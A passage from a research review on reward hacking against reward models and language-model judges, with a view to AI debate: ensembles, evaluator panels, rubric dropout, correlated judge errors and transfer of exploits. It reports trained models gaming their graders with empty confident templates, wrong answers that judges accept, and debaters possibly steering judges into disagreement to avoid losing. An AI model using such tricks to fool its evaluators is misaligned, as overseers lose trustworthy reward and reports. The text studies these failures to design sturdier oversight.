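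In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) build the variety into a single network. They copy some of its layers into eight "experts", train them to handle different inputs, and merge them back into an ordinary reward model. In PPO training, versions that used four or six experts at a time generally earned a higher gold reward than four-member ensembles or a merged model of the earlier kind. The gold reward still fell after its peak, but by less than with an ordinary reward model. The gold model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have missed hacks that work on both models.

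A different approach is to update the reward model as the policy changes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds in which they collected new comparisons of the current policy's answers, trained a new reward model and optimised the policy again. Averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds, which had learned from quite different answers, brought little benefit over using the latest one alone. Training one reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, though some overoptimisation remained after four rounds. With larger reward models, using the mean or minimum score across rounds did nearly as well.

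For debate, this suggests that fresh human verdicts on the debaters' latest arguments might help more than extra judges. However, correcting known weaknesses may only lead debaters to exploit others. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model that researchers retrained on examples of the exploits a policy had found. The next policy hacked it too, mostly in different ways.

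*Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) compared ways of training models to fill in missing parts of pictures, using reward models with different biases in brightness, composition and colour. Averaging the reward models' preferences gave the best results across the benchmarks, probably because the biases partly cancelled. The same could happen in debate if some judges favour confident arguments and others penalise them.

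### Prompts, model families and seeds

Giving one judge model two different prompts may produce about as much variety as fine-tuning it with two different seeds. This is an inference, because none of the ensemble experiments trained debaters or compared judge prompts. Reward models fine-tuned with different seeds share a pretrained model and make many of the same mistakes under optimisation, and a new prompt doesn't change the judge's weights at all. If a debater finds an argument that the judge misreads because of its pretraining, changing the judge's persona from an engineer to a teacher may not help.

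One advantage of prompts over seeds is that a designer can choose how they vary the judges. A new seed changes a reward model in unplanned ways, whereas Zhou made a judge far stricter by telling it to commit to its own answer first. Prompts that make judges follow different procedures might therefore add more useful variety than prompts that only change the judge's persona.

Judges from different developers should differ at least as much as the members of a pretrain ensemble, because those members share an architecture and a source of training text. But models from different developers still learn from overlapping text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, using several prompted evaluators together did not prevent late collapse.

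A designer can measure this variety before relying on it by training debaters against one judge for a while, then showing the resulting debates to the others. This would be more informative than comparing the judges on ordinary debates. The 25 reward models in each of Eisenstein and colleagues' groups had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary data but still scored optimised outputs differently. If a judge with a different prompt favours the same bad arguments as the first judge, and a judge built on a different model doesn't, the different model is the better addition.

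None of these policies faced an opponent, and adding one could change the results. A critic could point out that a summary leaves out every number, and a judge might then lower its score. It is less clear what a critic could say against an answer written as a list if the judges simply like lists.

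## Evaluator panels and randomly dropped grading criteria

Two experiments from 2026 varied the grader during reinforcement learning. One averaged the opinions of four language models, which didn't prevent a late collapse in accuracy. The other hid a random part of the grading rubric at each step, which slowed a similar decline, though the headline numbers overstate the effect. Neither experiment used debate, but both used prompted language models as graders, and debate judges are usually prompted language models too.

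### Four evaluators and one question

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. An evaluator read the problem, the solution and the final answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". At first the model being trained was its own evaluator. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as when a program checked the answers.

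Much longer training undid this. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply, and the solutions became full of repeated answers and phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one problem, Danny has ordered $15 of food and needs to reach $18 for free delivery. The model gave 12 as the answer before doing any work, wrote that the order came to $18, and finished with 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to say yes whatever the question.

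They then tried a panel of four evaluators. One was still the model being trained, and the others were frozen copies of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. With one question and equal weights, the reward was

(log p_1 + log p_2 + log p_3 + log p_4) / 4,

where p_i is evaluator i's probability of "Yes".

Averaging logarithms penalises a single low score much more than averaging probabilities does. If three evaluators give a solution 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the mean probability is 0.68, which beats a solution that gets 0.6 from everyone. But its mean logarithm only equals that of a solution that gets 0.29 from everyone. One very sceptical evaluator could therefore almost veto a solution, which should have made tricks harder to learn than under a plain average of probabilities.

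The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the panel's reward kept rising. The model learned the same kind of empty reasoning template, and most of the evaluators endorsed it. Dividing rewards by a group's standard deviation can favour a trick, but that cannot be the cause here because Rentschler and Roberts only subtracted the group mean.

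The panel could have been more varied. All four evaluators answered the same question, and agreement always earned the reward. If the underlying flaw was that evaluators said yes too readily, asking some of them whether the answer was wrong and rewarding "No" might have helped more. A phrase that makes a model agree with anything would then lower the reward from those evaluators.

Logarithms would also cause trouble in a debate, because they would give both debaters a reason to leave the judge undecided. If one debater received log p and the other log(1 − p), their rewards would add up to −1.39 when the judge is undecided and −2.41 when it is 90% sure.

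### Showing the evaluator some of the answers

After going back to a single evaluator, Rentschler and Roberts had more success by showing it the correct answer on a random share of training prompts. The model writing the solutions did not see these answers. Accuracy stayed stable through the long training run when the evaluator saw answers on 10% of prompts, and declined only slightly when it saw them on 1%. Each update used 96 prompts, so 1% is about one known answer per update.

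One possible explanation is that the known answers anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. A more direct explanation is that the model can't distinguish prompts that come with a known answer from those that don't, so it can't learn to use misleading arguments only where the answer is missing. A template that wins approval for wrong answers will sometimes be graded by an evaluator that can detect the errors.

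Suppose an evaluator without the answer gives an honest, correct solution 0.95 and a hacked, wrong one 0.99. With the answer, it gives the honest solution 0.99 and the hacked one 0.001. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability, the hack earns 0.04 more than the honest solution on an ordinary prompt and 6.9 less on one with a known answer, so it earns less on average once about 0.6% of prompts have known answers. If the reward were the plain probability, the threshold would be about 4%. Known answers on 1% of prompts may therefore have been enough partly because the reward was logarithmic, and a debate trainer who averages ordinary votes would probably need more of them.

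*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves why another evaluator can't take the place of a known answer. The paper writes each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus that judge's error. If we raise the quality by any amount h and lower every judge's error by h, all the scores stay the same. So when four judges each rate a confident answer 0.3 higher than a plain one, we can't tell from the scores whether the confident answer is better or all four judges overrate confidence. A fifth judge that also rates it 0.3 higher doesn't settle the question, but a known answer can.

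Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, also found that including problems with known answers stabilised training. They rewarded small models using a judge's preference for "Yes" over "No", a second evaluator's estimate of whether a solution was correct, or both. For a model with 125 million parameters, either evaluator alone brought accuracy on GSM8K to about 33%, and the two together brought it to 40.7%. Adding problems with known answers didn't raise accuracy further (it was 40.1%), but without them training could collapse after its peak.

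The increase from 33% to 40.7% is some evidence for combining different kinds of evaluators. But the second evaluator had been trained on GSM8K solutions, so it probably added some information about correctness as well as a different assessment.

Known answers also have limits. In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,000 mathematics problems with answers, and it reached an average accuracy of 39.4%. When they added 3,000 problems without answers and rewarded the model's confidence on them, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. It reached 42.6% when they limited the unanswered problems to those on which the model's progress resembled its progress on the answered ones.

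Anchors from one subject may not help with another. In a further test, half the training questions were mathematical and half were not, and the researchers supplied answers only for the mathematical half. This lowered average scores on the non-mathematical tests for three of the four simple reward methods, compared with supplying no answers. A debate trainer would face a similar mismatch, because the questions with known answers will mostly be easier than the ones debate is meant for. If debaters can recognise the harder questions, they can use their tricks only on those.

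In a solver-and-critic debate, known answers would also deter cheating by the solver more than by the critic. A solver that loses when it cheats can do better by giving a correct solution, but a critic facing a correct solution would still have little to lose by trying to trick the judge.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Many developers now grade open-ended answers with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train models on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

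Some criteria are easy to satisfy without improving the answer. One medical prompt asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. Its 16 criteria include giving the right age range, but also giving a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and using the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts, so a model can earn credit on all of them by opening every answer with a tidy summary.

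Rubric Dropout removes a new random fraction of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so the comparison between them is fair. The judge still scores every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, dropping none, about 30% or about 50% of the grading criteria. For the largest model on medical questions, they also tried dropping 20%, 40% and 60%. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on new prompts from HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. They used GPT-4o-mini's marks as the proxy score and those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much to run, as the gold score.

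Without dropout of grading criteria, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

The table gives average scores over steps 400 to 600, after the decline had begun. Each cell shows the gold score followed by the proxy score, which is the gold score plus the reported gap.

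| Test and model size | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 28.2 / 68.5 | 29.2 / 67.9 | 30.1 / 68.5 |
| Medical, 4B | 23.2 / 70.1 | 23.9 / 67.1 | 26.2 / 70.6 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 16.3 / 66.3 | 18.0 / 68.7 | 16.3 / 68.8 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 / 87.6 | 56.8 / 86.7 | 57.4 / 86.9 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 / 88.2 | 47.0 / 87.1 | 43.7 / 86.9 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 / 82.5 | 36.8 / 82.0 | 37.8 / 81.7 |

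Dropout usually raised the gold score a little and barely changed the proxy score from GPT-4o-mini. Peak gold scores were similar with and without dropout, so the benefit came from a slower decline after the peak. That decline was still large. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 18.0 points from its peak with 30% dropout and 16.4 points with 50%.

The medical gains are less certain than they appear in the table. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with 50% dropout. One run averaged 26.2, which is the figure in the table, and the other averaged 23.1, just below the run without dropout. These two runs with the same settings differed by more than any medical gain in the table. The science gains of up to 7 points are more convincing, but each comes from one training run.

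Too much dropout was counterproductive: with 60% of criteria hidden, the largest model's medical gold score was 27.7, slightly below the result without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. Losing some criteria seems tolerable, though, since incomplete rubrics lowered scores only gradually in an experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*. Rubrics with reversed criteria cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9 in the same experiment.

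### What random dropping changes

On average, a reduced rubric rewards the same things as the full one. If the algorithm drops each criterion with probability f, every response's expected lead over the others is multiplied by 1 − f, so the ranking stays the same. Similarly, one randomly drawn judge gives the same expected reward as the whole population.

The noise does change, by different amounts for different responses. Suppose response A leads its group by 3 points because it meets one criterion of weight 3, while response B leads by 3 points because it meets three criteria of weight 1. If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, both have an expected lead of 1.5. But A's lead is either 3 or 0, with a standard deviation of 1.5, while B's has a standard deviation of 0.87. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of tricks that rely on a single criterion more than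 it slows broad improvement, though they call this an intuition, not an established mechanism. The averages are also equal only before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which depends on the criteria that remain.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random dropping. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This raised the average gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of subject and model size. The largest gain was again in the 4-billion-parameter medical model, but comparing the other pair of runs for that model gives a loss of 1.1 points. Still, the same logic applies to near-copies of a gullible judge in a population.

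### Averaging evaluators or hiding criteria

Rentschler and Roberts trained until accuracy, measured against correct answers, collapsed. Yang and colleagues compared average gold scores over a fixed stretch of training, in which quality declined under both conditions. These differences in training and measurement may explain part of the apparent difference in results, so the experiments don't show that hiding criteria works and averaging evaluators fails.

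The location of the exploitable errors is probably the best explanation for the rest. Confident assertions of correctness swayed all four evaluators, so averaging their scores did not remove this weakness. Some of the tricks in rubric training depended on individual criteria, so hiding those criteria sometimes removed the reward for using the tricks. If this is right, dropout should do little about errors that GPT-4o-mini makes on every kind of criterion.

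The results roughly fit that prediction. Without dropout, 40.4% of all the criteria in the 8-billion-parameter model's medical tests were marked as met by GPT-4o-mini but rejected by Claude. With 50% dropout, that share fell only to 37.2%, though in science it fell further, from 37.3% to 29.5%.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that judges made such errors by accepting answers that met only one part of a two-part criterion, inferring claims the answer never made, or giving credit just for being on topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Because the errors come from how a judge reads criteria in general, grading on a random half of the rubric is about as vulnerable to them as grading on all of it.

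Randomly dropping criteria also can't add ones that the rubric leaves out. Even when Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the stronger judge, strong judges given no rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers*. Training had made the answers more complete, but less concise and less factually correct.

Two other results support the idea that dropout works by weakening the reward for individual criteria. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the gains were largest on criteria that need real content. With 50% dropout, for example, Claude judged that science responses met 55.9% of the criteria that ask for a comparison, up from 41.9%. A method that instead gave more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most ended with a medical gold score of 27.0, below the 28.2 of ordinary training.

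Slower learning could explain much of this too. Late in training, the models met about 97% of the training criteria according to GPT-4o-mini, so few criteria still separated one response from another. If dropout hides the only criterion that separates the 16 responses to a prompt, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Dropout might then mainly reduce the amount of training after the peak. Yang and colleagues partly address this by comparing runs at the point where GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 40% of medical criteria. The gold score there was 31.3% with dropout and 28.5% without. But they don't report a run with a lower learning rate, or one with equally large random noise added to the reward, and either would have been a better test.

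It may also matter that dropout kept changing the grading criteria, while the panel used the same four evaluators every time. Drawing one of the four at random for each prompt would have tested this, since it changes the noise but not the expected reward.

*Judging the Judges* comes closest to comparing averaging ratings with dropping some of them when the graders are whole models. It used two judges to train Qwen3-4B-Base on medical rubrics. Averaging their ratings gave a HealthBench score of 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training with each judge alone. When training ignored the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347. This suggests that averaging can hide useful information about which rewards to distrust. However, the result depended heavily on the cutoff. On a smaller test set, a slightly stricter or looser cutoff did worse than no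 filter.

Such a filter can't catch errors that both judges make, and it discards cases in which one judge detects a problem that the other misses. It would also be easy to exploit. A debater that is about to lose could try to make the judges disagree, since having the debate excluded from training is better for it than losing.

### What neither experiment controls for

An opponent might have changed both results. It could have pointed out that Danny's food came to $15, which any evaluator could check, but it would have had less to criticize in an answer that uses the phrase "ligament laxity" to satisfy the rubric.

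Rentschler and Roberts also didn't compare their panel with four readings by one model, or with a panel of different members, so we can't tell how much of the smoother curve came from variety and how much from averaging out noise. Their runs with known answers used a single evaluator, so it is unclear whether a varied panel would need fewer known answers to stay stable.

The rubric experiment's main weakness is that its gold score is only another model's judgment. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in a gold judge cannot be distinguished from an error that all the other judges share, so the size of the gap between proxy and gold is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues rely instead on the two scores moving in opposite directions, which a constant bias in either judge could not produce. But Claude's errors might change as the answers become more formulaic. Afrin and Shihab propose using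 two checks that fail in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a held-out judge.

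## Do different judge models make the same mistakes?

Judge populations and held-out judges are useful only if the judges make different mistakes. On ordinary test items, judge models make many of the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. Training can make this problem worse, but exploits learned against one judge don't always work on another.

### Counting effective judges

One way to measure the overlap is to ask how many fully independent judges would reduce error as much as the panel does. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of judges is

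n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula for a panel's variance gives the number of independent judges the panel is equivalent to. Seven judges with uncorrelated errors count as seven independent judges. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.68, they count as 1.38, and if it is 0.95, they count as 1.04. Adding judges cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, so at the correlation of 0.39 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a thousand judges would count as fewer than 2.6.

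Error correlations of 0.68 and 0.95 are realistic when all the votes come from one model. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled each judge repeatedly on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons between two answers. The error correlation between repeated votes was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

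If a judge is right about half the time and its errors on two readings of the same item have a correlation (ρ) of 0.95, the two verdicts will differ only 2.5% of the time. Most of its mistakes therefore come from how the model processes the item, and asking again mostly repeats them. Juries of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent.

### Different developers, similar errors

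*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge, while simulated independent judges reached about 94%.

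Model family explained little of this overlap. The average correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93. With the original average correlation, seven judges would have had an effective number of 2.1, so the best judges' errors were more alike than average, probably because they failed on the same hard items.

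Mixing model families helped more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping data. The error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Even so, the 21 configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

New prompts seem to add even less variety than new models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. The experiment did not test personas, which might change a judge's reading more than rewording does. By a rough estimate from pooled labels, ten human annotators would count as four to six effective votes, so people may add more variety than new models or prompts.

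*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on similar tasks and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. It also compared the panel with the full spread of human opinion on each item. By that standard, the panel's average verdict was as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels, but the judges' deviations from human opinion were as varied as those of 4.2 to 6.5 people. A panel can therefore match more people in variety than in accuracy, because deviations in different directions don't necessarily cancel. In a constructed four-judge example, variety rose by 14% while squared error rose by 25%.

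Choosing judges partly for variety can still help. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. Across four datasets, this raised their measure of variety by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The swaps replaced judges ranked in the top six for accuracy with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. A less accurate judge that makes different mistakes can therefore help more than another highly accurate one, although finding it this way requires items with known labels.

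### More capable judges err more alike

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared a much larger set of models, 130 in all, on multiple-choice questions. Here too, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison was limited to models from different developers.

Raw agreement would exaggerate this trend, because two accurate models agree often just by both being right. Goel and colleagues therefore used a measure of the form

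(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time and make errors independently would agree on 82% of items. If they actually agree on 91%, the measure is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full version also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

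Those 130 models are old, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found a large overlap in errors among newer ones, including models of quite different design. The grading model Jev returns only probabilities, whereas ordinary language models can reason before answering. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of human-rated essays, dialogues and chatbot answers. Three recent models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong rating in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For a similar grading model from Perplexity, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

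Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. But judges also made the same errors on items where the raters agreed. Shared training data may be one cause, since the code that trained Perplexity's model used an OpenAI model to label some of the training examples.

Repeated errors were most common among the verdicts in which Jev was most confident. This is another reason to be careful about weighting verdicts by the judges' confidence.

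### Judges that resemble the debater

A judge can also share mistakes with the model it is judging. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' real accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Qwen model's accuracy was 41% and the Llama model's was 51%.

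In debate, a false claim that the solver sincerely believes may therefore get past a similar judge without any judge hacking. The critic might miss it too, especially if the same model plays both solver and critic. Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more when their errors had differed from their supervisors'. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after they controlled for the accuracy gap. This is some reason to choose judges that differ from the debaters as well as from each other, although supervised training on labels is very different from debate.

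### Errors that training finds

The effective number of judges describes average error on a fixed set of items. It depends on whether judges err on the same items, so it can stay high even when training raises every judge's error rate. Suppose training has made three judges each accept 90% of wrong answers, with independent errors. Their error correlation is zero, so they count as three full judges, yet a majority vote accepts 97% of wrong answers.

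Something close to this happened when Zhou trained a Qwen model against its own verdicts. Afterwards, Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges tended to accept the same wrong answers, with pairwise correlations of 0.29 to 0.38, no higher than is usual on ordinary items. The three judges unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent at the same individual rates, they would still have unanimously accepted 47%, so most of the failure came from high error rates and not from the remaining correlation.

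Judges of similar size differ greatly in how far training raises those rates. Wang measured this with the fooled fraction,

(late acceptance − initial acceptance) / (1 − initial acceptance),

where acceptance means the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. It is 0 if the judge is no easier to fool than before training and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. With the same small policy and judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the fooled fraction levelled off at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

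The three judges had looked more alike before training. Given one right and one wrong answer, the Qwen judge scored the right one higher 89% of the time, compared with 84% for Llama and 83% for OLMo.

The policies learned some habits that were specific to the judge. With a small Llama judge, they often began to introduce the final answer with a phrase common in Llama's writing. In all eight runs with a similar-sized Qwen judge, they kept their original format. A varied population of judges would reward habits like this one less.

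### When an exploit works on another judge

Wang also tested whether exploits transferred by showing a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly transferred, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. A negative value means that Llama accepted these answers less often than it had accepted wrong answers before training. Answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges partly transferred, with values from 0.07 to 0.36. The values for the strongest judge may be slightly off because they include some correct answers that the scoring program had mistakenly marked wrong.

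Zhou, by contrast, reported clear transfer between model families. The policy had trained only against the Qwen3-4B judge. The table converts Zhou's results into fooled fractions because the two experiments used different scales.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.60 |
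| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.17 |

Llama's value of 0.17 is within the range that Wang found for exploits of the stronger Qwen judges. The experiments' results on transfer from Qwen to Llama are therefore roughly consistent, at least when the original judge is not too weak. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from Gemma, which Wang did not test and which was lenient even before training.

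The weakest judge in Wang's experiment may have produced less transfer because it put little pressure on the policy. Late in training it accepted 98% to 99% of wrong answers, so an answer didn't have to be convincing to fool it. A stricter judge filters out the less plausible answers, and the rest are presumably more likely to fool other judges. But the evidence for this is thin. In the samples Wang checked, simple arithmetic slips were about equally common under all three Qwen judges.

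The comparison is also rough because Wang re-scored only the answers that had fooled the original judge, while Zhou re-scored all the wrong answers. The policies and acceptance thresholds differed too.

Exploits can also work on judges much stronger than the policy that found them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned patterns that fooled GPT-4.1.

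### Training against three families at once

Zhou also trained a policy against Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges together, treating an answer as good only if all three accepted it. This is effectively a small varied population with the minimum rule, but without an opponent. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy stayed the same. A held-out Qwen judge with 14 billion parameters accepted 56% of wrong answers before this training and 85% afterwards.

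Training against the single Qwen judge had raised the same held-out judge's figure to 77%, though on a larger set of questions. Requiring approval from three families may therefore have taught the policy to make mistakes that convince a wider range of judges. But the held-out judge came from the same family as one of the training judges, so a judge from a fourth family would have been a better test.

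Zhou explains this with a model in which every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers, and all three accept the same wrong answer 36% of the time, compared with 12.5% if their errors were independent. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, that figure rises to 73%. The mean, median and minimum across judges all rise with plausibility, as they do with any shared flaw.

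Changing the judge's procedure worked better. When the judge had to solve the problem without seeing the candidate's answer, and the reward depended on whether the two answers matched, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training. This method only works if the judge can solve the problem, which is a serious limitation for debate because debate is most useful on questions the judge can't solve alone. In a test on programming tasks, an 8-billion-parameter judge became harder to fool when it committed to its own solution first, but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge became slightly easier to fool.

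Zhou did not test debate, so the results don't show that a varied population would fail when a critic can point out specific mistakes.

### Which flaws training finds first

A judge may have many exploitable flaws that a debater never discovers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaws a model would learn to exploit during training. They trained a small model on mathematics problems against seven judges and studied 14 kinds of answer that contain no real solution but that judges sometimes approve. Unlike most debate judges, these judges could see the correct answer.

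The researchers scored each flaw by its exposure,

responses per training step × share of responses with the flaw × chance that the judge accepts it.

Exposure to a flaw is the expected number of times per step that training rewards it. The model rarely produced answers with these flaws naturally, so the researchers added some to its earlier training data in varying amounts. In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the flaw with the highest exposure was always the first to take off, while the flaw that the judge accepted most often was first in only six. The time to takeoff roughly halved when exposure doubled.

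The same arithmetic suggests that varied judges can delay flaws that only some of them accept. Suppose 1% of 256 responses per step contain a flaw that one judge accepts 90% of the time. Training with that judge alone rewards the flaw about 2.3 times per step. If only one judge in an equally weighted population of five accepts it, training rewards it about 0.46 times per step, so it should take roughly five times as long to take off. In the main runs, no flaw with an exposure below 1.9 took off within 300 steps. If all five judges accept the flaw, the population doesn't delay it.

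In several runs, a second exploit became common later, and the judge usually accepted it more often than the first. Once most responses in a group use one exploit, another spreads only if the judge accepts it more often. In a judge population, this should favour flaws that more of the judges share. A short experiment could therefore detect debaters exploiting one judge's quirk but miss the shared flaw that replaces it later.

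Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit was often the only rewarded response in its group and so got a large advantage. Debate is also meant for hard problems, though a critic could easily point out that an answer contains no solution. For subtler flaws, the main difficulty is that a designer must already know about a flaw to measure whether critics expose it.

### Choosing judges

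Testing whether exploits transfer between candidates is a better way to choose a judge population than counting vendors, as the reward-model experiments suggested. Repeating the test with each candidate as the training judge, and measuring how much the others' error rates rise, would show which judges share exploitable errors. The strongest candidates are particularly important to test, because exploits that fool them seem more likely to work on other judges. They may still belong in the population, since larger judges were harder to fool within each family that Wang tested.

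The test should include correct answers as well as wrong ones, because testing only wrong answers can make a judge look more useful than it is. In Zhou's experiment, the Llama judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose only from 48% to 57%, but its acceptance of correct answers fell from 75% to 65%, so the gap between the two shrank from 27 points to 8.

Testing judges one at a time can also miss arguments that debaters would find only by training against the whole population, so a trial run with the full population is necessary. It should include a held-out judge from another model family and, if possible, one that follows a different procedure. Both the single-judge tests and the trial run need questions with known answers.

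It can be worth including two judges from the same developer if they fail differently. Lyu and colleagues compared a small DeepSeek model with a verifier that other researchers had fine-tuned from it. The verifier accepted one kind of empty answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. The verifier was more accurate on ordinary answers, but it was exploited during training in all three runs on hard problems, while the original was exploited in one of three.

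## Debates judged by panels with different models, personas and beliefs

Most measurements of shared judge errors use single answers or short test items. Carro and colleagues showed whole debates to panels of judges with different beliefs, personas and models. This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing a varied judge population. They didn't train the debaters, so their results show how accurate such panels are on ordinary debates but not how well the panels resist judge hacking.

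### Giving judges true and false beliefs

The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. For each one, the researchers wrote a general pair of statements, one true and one false, then ten narrower pairs. One general pair was about whether anyone has built an exascale computer, which performs a billion billion calculations per second. One of its narrower pairs was about whether the Frontier computer reached that speed in 2022 or only became the first public petascale computer, which would be a thousand times slower.

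Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two narrow statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Before reading the debate, every judge chose a statement and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. After reading it, they chose again.

Roughly half of the human participants held the false general belief, so it was easy to find people who started out wrong. But without a planted belief, five proprietary models chose the right narrow statement 85% to 93% of the time before reading a debate. The researchers therefore wrote a true or false general belief into each model judge's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The judges' first answers then matched the planted belief 87% of the time.

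The prompts told judges to answer from the planted belief and ignore their general knowledge, but also to revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may have seemed to conflict. A judge that looks stubborn may have given more weight to the first instruction than to the second.

### Votes by people and by models

Each panel had three or seven model judges, and either the true or the false belief had a majority of one. For each debate, the researchers compared two panels that differed only in the belief of a single judge. In uniform panels, every judge was Claude Sonnet 4. In diverse panels, each judge was a model chosen at random from five by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with a persona that specified disability status, religion, race, gender and political affiliation.

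Some panels voted, either by simple majority or with votes weighted by the judges' stated confidence. Others deliberated for three rounds, in which judges shared their main points, replied to each other and gave final verdicts. In one version, the judges had to agree on a single verdict.

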